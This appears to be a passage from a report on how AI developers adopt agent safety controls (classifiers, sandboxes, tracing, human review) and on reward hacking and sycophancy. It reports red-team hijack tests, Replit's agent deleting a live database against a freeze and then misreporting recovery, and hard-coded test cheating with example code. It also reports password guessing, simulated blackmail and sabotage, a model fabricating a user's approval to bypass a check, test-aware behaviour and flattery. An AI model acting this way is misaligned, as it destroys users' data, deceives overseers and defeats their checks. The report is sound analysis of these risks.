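Tests with deliberate attacks are more relevant to misalignment, although they do not reproduce it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A developer that builds a control for everyday mistakes can therefore strengthen it against hostile behaviour later, if it chooses to do the extra work.

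In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions. None succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off. The models' own resistance therefore accounts for almost all of the result, and the test reveals little about auto mode. The effect of a reviewer was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

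A sandbox can stop some attacks that a classifier would miss. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, which the agent carried out in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have worked. Sandboxes can also fail, as an outside researcher showed with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Data could leave it through a destination that its sandbox allowed. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

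### The redesign of Claude Cowork

Most users of Claude Cowork are not programmers and cannot judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic therefore put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's real one. The agent could reach only the folders the user had chosen, and it had no part outside the virtual machine that could grant an exception.

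This strict design made Cowork less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not respond, even to help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user and decides what to do next outside the virtual machine, and left the part that runs code inside. The virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. Anthropic judged that the change had "minimal security impact" but gave no test results to support this.

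Anthropic also moved the add-ons that connect Cowork to other local programs out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some also had to work with programs outside it. Administrators now decide which add-ons employees may use.

Isolation was a stronger safety control, but it also hid Cowork's activity from customers' security software. Many companies install programs that monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack, but these could not detect activity inside the virtual machine. When customers' security teams asked why, Anthropic offered event logs that they could collect afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

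The original design may still have been a poor choice for safety overall. If Cowork often froze, some users would probably have switched to an agent with weaker isolation.

### Defaults at OpenAI, Google and Cursor

Sandboxes reduce interruptions at every company that has published figures, but not every company turns them on by default. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Cursor also uses a sandbox when it can. The code editor Zed does the same for its agent's commands, and blocks network requests unless the user allows them.

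Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. If a user turns it on but it cannot start, Claude Code keeps working and runs commands without it, unless the user or an administrator has set the program to stop instead (Anthropic's documentation). Google also lets users of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, choose whether to turn on a sandbox, which they can do with a setting or a command (Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*). In Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, the sandbox was off by default when the blogger DeepakNess tried it. A user on Google's forum later reported that a new installation gave the agent full access (*Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*).

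Maintenance is a more likely reason for Anthropic's choice than a small co-benefit, since the company reported an 84% fall in requests. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability. Auto mode needs no configuration, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and people who paid for the model through its API still started in manual mode in September. Most individual users therefore got, by default, the control that needs the least attention, even though it sometimes lets a dangerous action through.

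OpenAI and Cursor combine sandboxes with automatic approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions by Codex. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required.

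In separate tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a set of real ones. Because the tests used different kinds of data, these results don't establish that Auto-review is more accurate.

Cursor also added a sandbox after noticing that users were approving very broad groups of commands in advance (Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*). In May 2026 it made its own version of Auto-review the recommended default and stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, although they can still get the same effect with other settings (Cursor's *Run Modes*).

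### Fewer interruptions as a reason to adopt

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started building automatic approval himself. His colleagues hated answering permission requests, but the company's security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to skip them entirely. His prototype used a small AI model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the rest to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode appeared. Vorwerck wrote the account for Anthropic, which has an interest in satisfied customers, but the engineer began before any default or free offer could have influenced him. His case is therefore good evidence that the co-benefit creates demand.

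Staff at the companies that make these tools also use them widely. In April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed. Anthropic employees told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used auto mode (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But auto mode is Anthropic's internal default, so it is unclear how much of its use there is due to convenience and how much to the default.

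Customers have a financial reason to want fewer interruptions. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Among companies that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more code changes, though some of that difference may not be due to auto mode, because the keenest users may have adopted it first.

Sandboxes and automatic approval save interruptions only for users who would otherwise approve actions manually. For someone who has already switched the checks off, auto mode removes no requests and adds a short delay, so the only reason to adopt it is safety. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with the checks off. A cloud engineer at Gusto chose auto mode over no checks, partly for its protection against prompt injection, but others may need a default setting or a company rule to adopt it. If developers had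 never built in permission requests, sandboxes and automatic approval would have offered much less in everyday use.

The reviewing model also costs money to run. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team customers for it in August 2026, much as Google pays for the computers in OSS-Fuzz. One OpenAI customer found that automatic review dominated the company's usage chart and asked whether it could be turned off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*).

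Some users have removed or loosened a sandbox when it interfered with their work, as the co-benefit explanation predicts. DeepakNess turned off Antigravity's sandbox because it kept prompting him to run the same repair command. The software company makandra relaxed one restriction in Claude Code's sandbox. Emanuel (2026) explained in *Claude Code Sandbox* that without this change, the agent could not run the company's tests and would have had to work outside the sandbox more often.

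## Recording, testing and approving the work of deployed agents

Sandboxes and automatic approval limit what an agent can do. Companies that let agents serve customers or change live systems also have to find out what an agent did, test how well it does its job, and decide which of its changes need a person's approval. Most companies that build agents now record what the agents do, partly because the records help developers fix everyday bugs. Fewer test them systematically. Replit and Amazon tightened their controls after accidents.

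### What a trace contains

Tracing means recording each step and tool call of an agent so that people can reconstruct what it did. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer reports that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The trace might look like this:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Agent receives the complaint | Broken lamp, order 1042 |
| 10:02:09 | Agent looks up the order | One lamp, $60, delivered |
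| 10:02:14 | Agent requests a $60 refund | No reply after 30 seconds |
| 10:02:44 | Agent requests a $60 refund again | Refund completed |
| 10:02:49 | Agent writes to the customer | Confirms a refund of $60 |

The payment company had completed the first refund too, but its reply got lost, so the customer received $120. The agent's final message looks correct, and the shop's accounts show only that too much money went out. With the trace, a developer can see within minutes that the agent repeated a request that had already worked. She can make the refund tool check for an earlier refund, then turn the case into an evaluation, a repeatable test of how the agent handles a lost reply.

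Someone investigating serious harm would use the same kind of record. If a thief hid instructions in a complaint and the agent sent him hundreds of refunds, the traces would show which message started it, which tools the agent used and which orders it affected. But the investigator needs records that cover every task, go back far enough and are safe from tampering, whereas a developer can often manage with a sample of recent failures.

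Sometimes nobody knows at first whether a problem is an ordinary fault or a security threat. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that sends thousands of requests a minute to a company's internal service. Engineers see a performance fault, while security staff see what looks like an attempt to overwhelm the service.

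Most of the faults developers look for in traces are mundane. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from more than a thousand of its monitoring customers, found that 2% of calls to AI models failed in March 2026. Almost a third of those failures came from exceeding a usage limit, such as the number of requests a model provider accepts. An agent that keeps retrying adds to the load and can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure. Developers have reason to record such retries even if they never think about severe harm.

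### How many companies record and test their agents

*State of Agent Engineering* gives figures for several controls from the same group of respondents. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, received 1,340 responses to the public survey in late 2025. "Observability" is the industry's broad term for logs, measurements and traces that help people understand what software is doing.

| Practice | What it involves | Share of respondents |
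|---|---|---|
| Some observability | Any records of how the agent is working | 89% |
| Detailed tracing | Records of individual steps and tool calls | 62% |
| Offline evaluations | Running the agent on a set of test tasks | 52.4% |
| Online evaluations | Scoring the agent's work in real use | 37.3% |

LangChain sells tools for tracing and evaluation, and respondents chose whether to answer its survey. Nearly two-thirds worked in technology. Their companies probably use these tools more than others do, so the true rates are likely to be lower. This matters less when comparing one practice with another, because the same people answered about all of them.

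Recording is more common than testing, which fits the co-benefit explanation. A trace is useful the first time an agent fails, while the benefit of a good test is harder to notice because the failure never happens. But recording also takes less thought, since a team can't evaluate an agent until someone collects tasks and decides what counts as a good answer. LangChain likewise thinks offline evaluations are more common than online ones because they are easier to start. Tracing may therefore have spread further because of a lower cost, *c*, in the adoption rule rather than a larger co-benefit, *r*.

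Among respondents whose agents were already in real use, 94% had some observability, 71.5% had detailed tracing and 44.8% ran online evaluations. These teams have both more everyday faults to fix and more to lose from a serious accident, so either could explain their higher rates.

A third of respondents named quality as their main obstacle to deploying agents, and their evaluations cover things like factual accuracy and whether the agent follows guidelines. An agent could pass all of these tests and still obey instructions that a thief has hidden in a complaint, so the figures do not mean that half of these companies test for dangerous behaviour.

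### What developers publish about safety

Public information about safety testing is much scarcer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each, including protections against harmful actions, test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Other developers often relied on tests of the underlying model, which leave out the tools and permissions that let an agent do damage.

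Comparing these four agents with the 52.4% of LangChain's respondents who ran offline evaluations cannot show that companies test for quality but not for safety. The index measures disclosure, and a company may run tests without publishing them. HubSpot, for instance, reported that an outside firm had tested the security of its Breeze agents but gave no methods or results. Staufer and colleagues marked an entry "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. The index also covers 30 finished products, while LangChain surveyed people at all sorts of companies, half of them with fewer than 100 employees.

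Comparing results within the index is fairer, because the researchers held every developer to the same standard. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test scores, while 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The numbers are small, but developers seem more willing to publish results that help sell a product. A developer can get the co-benefit of testing, a better product, without publishing anything. Publishing mostly helps other people judge the risk, and it may embarrass the developer.

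Disclosure was also less complete for business platforms on which customers build their own agents, where 66% of the safety entries had no information, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. These platforms often leave the customer to choose the protections. Someone harmed by such an agent may find that neither the platform company nor its customer has published evidence of how the agent behaves.

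### The cost of keeping traces and judging results

By late 2026 many companies were struggling with the cost of their records. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 engineers and IT staff in ten countries. In *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, Gibson (2026) reports that 57% said collecting and storing monitoring data cost more than the systems being monitored. Pogorelec reports that half had received a surprise bill for such data during the year.

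Splunk's 57% covers monitoring in general, so agents are only part of the cause. In *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026), Splunk's general manager, Kamal Hathi, says that an agent in real use produces four to five times more monitoring data. Apica's *The Agentic AI Telemetry Crisis* (2026) surveyed 300 companies about agents directly, and 69% said that monitoring their agents cost more than the computing the agents used. Splunk and Apica both sell products that they say will control these costs, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

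High costs have not stopped companies from buying more. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, found that 78% of 300 IT leaders had increased their spending on observability over the past year. Costs are more likely to affect how much a company records and how long it keeps the data. At a steady volume, keeping traces for a year takes about twelve times as much storage as keeping them for a month. Developers usually need a trace soon after a bug appears, so keeping traces for the other eleven months brings little co-benefit, though an investigator may need them if harm comes to light late. Airlines deleted detailed flight data early because they feared how others might use it, and an AI company could create the same gap in its records by deleting traces to save money.

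A company also cannot judge the quality of an agent's work just by storing a trace. In the Splunk survey, 56% of respondents could not measure the quality of a model's responses or similar aspects of its performance. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 85% thought it important to see when a model invents facts, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively. Part of the difficulty is organisational, since 38% had not settled who was responsible for monitoring AI.

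These gaps make it harder to catch ordinary bugs as well as safety problems. A company that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will overlook many ordinary faults in its traces and struggle to write evaluations that catch them next time. Yet 62% of the respondents frequently used agents to work out why their systems had failed. Engineers then spend time checking the agent's reasoning before they trust it.

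### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands after getting empty results from the database.

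The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that he restored the records himself. An agent's own account of an accident is therefore a poor substitute for a record of its actions. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested because the app was only a demonstration, although the records were real.

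The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Replit used one database for testing and for the live app, so nothing in the system prevented an agent at work on a test from deleting live data. Within 72 hours of the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced several changes:

- Replit would give each app separate databases for development and live use.
- It would make it easier to restore earlier versions, and give the agent access to Replit's own instructions for doing so.
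- It would add a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the team had started to separate the databases to rule out a repeat. His statement is unusually direct evidence that an accident led to a control. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that the separation also let developers preview and test changes to a database without endangering live data. That everyday benefit was available before July 2025, but it had not led Replit to separate the databases by default. The accident probably changed the company's priorities, and the everyday benefit made the new default easier for customers to accept.

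By November 2026, Replit's agent could not modify the live database and could read only a copy of it, according to the company's documentation. This restriction is stricter than a warning or a permission request. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but approval fatigue could still let a mistake through. For example, if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the new name when asked, the data in that column disappears. Users can then restore the live database to an earlier point in time, which Replit's *Data recovery* offers for people's mistakes as well as the agent's.

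Replit's first round of changes left two problems open. SaaStr noted that the planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze on changes, and called for a record of every decision, code change and release by an AI. Such a record would mainly help after a failure, whereas separate databases make daily development safer. Replit may have separated the databases first because that was more useful, though enforcing a freeze may also have been harder to build.

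### Amazon's outages and disputed approvals

Reports that Amazon added approvals after AI-related outages combine two events, and Amazon confirms only part of the story.

In December 2025 a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused it. According to Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Kiro had torn down and replaced part of a live system. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

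Whichever account is right, Amazon did add safeguards. Its statement lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among them, meaning a colleague has to review access to live systems. Amazon presented this as a response to the incident, even though it described the disruption as extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it. It did not present the review as a rule for AI, and a reviewer can catch a person's mistakes as well as an agent's.

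The second event was a run of four serious outages on Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares press reports of Amazon's internal documents with the company's denials. The Financial Times reported that a briefing had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone had removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

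According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It said only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. It had updated its internal guidance in response.

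The senior sign-off is therefore unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence that accidents lead to stricter rules for AI. Both sides could be partly right if Amazon slowed down all changes to critical systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Extra approvals of either kind would take up engineers' time, whereas automatic approval became popular with programmers because it had the co-benefit of saving time. Amazon still had a reason to consider extra approvals, because it loses sales as soon as customers cannot pay.

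### Human review of changes to live systems

Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, in July and August 2026 suggest wider caution. VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share doing either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, usually for low-risk work, and 24% were preparing to. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

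This is a large change for one month, but the samples cannot show that companies in general changed their minds. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these respondents chose to take part. VentureBeat also surveyed a separate group each month. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. This difference does not explain the fall, because support among those decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

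The answers may have changed because of respondents' experience of accidents. Of the August respondents whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure customers noticed. Managers who have seen this happen have good reason not to rely on automated tests alone. But the question covered the previous 12 months, so many of the failures probably happened before the July survey, and VentureBeat did not establish the cause of the change.

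The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools nevertheless rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, so some organisations may have been adding automated tests while keeping a person in charge of the final decision. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation. Only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses requests when it should, down from 16% in July, before respondents apparently became more cautious.

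## Cheating on tests and flattery, two faults in trained models

Cheating on tests and flattery can both come from training, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model may learn to pass the automated tests a company relies on without doing the work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Customers dislike this once their software fails, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce it. Flattery is harder for the market to correct because customers may reward it.

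### How a model cheats on a test

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding model to add discount codes. Her only test applies a 10% discount to a $50 order and expects a total of $45. After several failed attempts, the model writes this:

```
def total(price, percent):
    if price == 50 and percent == 10:
        return 45
    return price
```

The code passes the test but gives no discount on any other order. A customer with a $200 order and a 10% discount code pays $200 instead of $180.

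A model can learn to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. If the grader only runs the test, a cheat gets the same score as an honest solution, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on software tests. The model's safety report, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, explains that the cheating usually began after several honest attempts had failed. Most often the model wrote code that just returned the test's expected values, but sometimes it changed the test to match its own output. It often left a comment marking the special case, which made the cheating easier for a programmer to spot.

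People who tried the model before its release missed the cheating because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in records of the model's training. Anthropic then changed the training, which made the cheating much less common but did not eliminate it. The company also advised customers to ask for general solutions and watch for unexpected changes to test files. Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the cheating, but needed its own monitoring to find it.

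### Test designs and cheating rates

Researchers can measure cheating by setting a coding task with no honest solution, so any model that passes must have cheated. Anthropic (2025) used such a test, called Claude Code Impossible Tasks, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected some of the figures. When it launched the two models in May 2025, the company said they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks prone to shortcuts.

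Testers can also leave a shortcut available and count how often the model takes it. The table shows results from both kinds of test. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models with the same version number are the same model with different safeguards.

| Test | Model | Attempts with cheating | With an extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% when told not to cheat |
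| Unfamiliar computer tasks | Mythos 5.1 | About 15% | Not reported |
| A task with a tempting shortcut | Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% when told the test measured behaviour |
| The same task | Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% when told the test measured behaviour |

The first result comes from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, which adds that Mythos Preview cheated less than all previous models. The second comes from Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The other two, which an outside tester produced in November, come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Because the tests differ, only the two Fable models can be compared directly.

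Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Fable 5.1, but it responded much more to being told about the test. A low cheating rate on a test the model recognises may therefore understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and called the results very tentative. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In some of the cases the grader flagged, the numbers in Fable 5.2's description of its solution differed from those in its code.

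Anthropic's own tests also suggest that newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during simulated sessions. In 43% of them, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected its behaviour, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticised Anthropic for giving little indication of how large the effect was.

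### Loopholes in training tasks

More capable models find loopholes that earlier ones missed. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on tasks in which it operated a computer through its screen. A few of these tasks opened on a login page but did not supply a password. The model scored higher when it guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", than when it stopped at the login page.

Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks without giving them the password. Every model tried to guess it in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks in about 20% of attempts. On a real company's computer, this behaviour could amount to a break-in.

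When Anthropic checked all its computer-use training tasks, it found that about half either rewarded cheating or had loopholes the model could exploit. It removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them, and added tasks that discouraged cheating. Its earlier checks had missed these problems because they used older, less capable models and because Anthropic had not rechecked old tasks. Even so, Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating across all its training was at or near the lowest of any recent Anthropic model.

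The developers of MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, used an AI agent to search their training tasks for loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that they closed the loopholes and reran the agent until it found no more. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers need to repeat such checks whenever they have a stronger model.

Customers may not mind some kinds of cheating. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined how models solved SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs that programmers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful repairs. A programmer who just wants a bug fixed may welcome a copied repair, as long as the model cites its source. But a company that chooses a model by its benchmark score may overestimate how well the model handles new problems, and the developer may win a sale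 because of the cheating.

Anthropic therefore also tests whether its models are open about what they have done. One test leaves a solution within the model's reach and measures how often the model uses it without telling the user (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Claude Sonnet 5. Another test uses records of training sessions in which Claude hid code changes from the grader. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work in a prompt that did not mention the changes, and the model disclosed them 96.2% of the time.

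### From cheating to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to accept the aims of their training.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the link using Llama 3.3, a Meta model with public weights. They took 103 coding problems and changed the tests to require wrong answers, so honest solutions would fail. They also told the model about possible cheats, such as ending the program before any test could run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating on almost every problem by the end.

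The researchers then tested the model in simulated situations outside coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it worked for an investment firm and could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the model more money to trade. Overall, models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The researchers think this happens because the model already associates reward hacking with misalignment, so rewarding the first also encourages the second.

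A model can also cheat its way past a safety control. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, and it found a case where Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something. The model quoted the user giving permission, but the user had never written those words. Anthropic found that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and judged that it did so to finish the user's task. Still, the same behaviour could defeat the approval checks that companies rely on to prevent serious accidents.

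### A remedy that leaves the cheating in place

In Anthropic's study, the most reliable way to prevent the wider misalignment was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One such prompt, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), includes the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and the explanation that this will help the developers understand weaknesses in their training tasks.

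The model still learns to cheat because cheating earns a high score. But the prompt presents cheating as something the developers want, so the training no longer encourages bad behaviour in general. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such prompts cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

The method's effect may depend on the model and on how the developer delivers the message. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. They also tried training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, without using the prompt later. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents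 or the prompt.

Inoculation prompting has almost no co-benefit, *r*, under the adoption rule. The shop's customers still don't get their discounts, even if the model is less likely to blackmail someone. The prompt may also make the model learn to cheat faster, which would make *r* negative. But adding a few sentences to the training instructions takes very little work, so a developer might use the method for safety alone.

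Closing the loopholes takes much more work, but it improves both the product and safety because the model has to learn to solve the problem. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it also kept misalignment low. Customer demand therefore gives developers a reason to close loopholes, but little reason to add inoculation prompts for the loopholes they miss.

### Training on human preferences

A computer can test whether a program runs, but writing a test for whether advice is clear or useful is much harder, so developers often ask people which of several answers they prefer. An influential early example was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted language models to do what users asked, because models trained only to predict text often failed to follow instructions or made things up.

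The researchers first trained a model on example answers written by people. They then had people rank several of its answers to the same request, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ, it predicts that the probability of a person preferring A is

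1 / (1 + *e*^−(*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is about 73%.

The alignment method OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models had a large co-benefit because it made the models more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022 and used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

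The same method can also teach a model to flatter. Suppose people compare two equally good answers and choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The reward model would learn to score agreement about 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning can exploit this small difference in every conversation, so a slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

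In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared it to a good report on a service outage.

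OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell homemade candles. The developer scores two possible answers for quality and for likely user approval, then combines each answer's two scores.

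| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total with 80% weight on quality | Total with 40% weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The flattering answer scores higher once quality has less than about 57% of the weight, even though neither answer has changed. A developer could lower the weight that far through several small adjustments that each seem harmless.

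OpenAI's usual pre-release tests of the update generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial against the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery and had no test for it before launch. The company released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

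The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement, and received lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

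OpenAI promised to change how it decides on launches:

- It would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a harmful personality, even if users in a trial liked the model.
- It would test for flattery before each release.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model before launch.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.

The first change matters most because it prevents high approval scores from overriding other evidence. Before then, OpenAI could already block launches over safety tests, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also measured deception and made-up facts, mainly to track its progress.

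### Do users prefer flattery?

Research supports OpenAI's view that user feedback can favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict,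 so it is partly an externality.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer trial might have shown that people grew tired of the flattery. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people could also return more often, leading a company to conclude that the model had improved. The study measured willingness to return after a brief experiment, not what people would do after months of use.

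Developers have tried to measure flattery without relying on users' approval. Anthropic searched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 9,833 conversations for signs that the model was putting the user's approval ahead of a good answer, and found them in 0.01%. That low rate is weak evidence that the model rarely flatters users, because a model can flatter someone without mentioning it in its reasoning.

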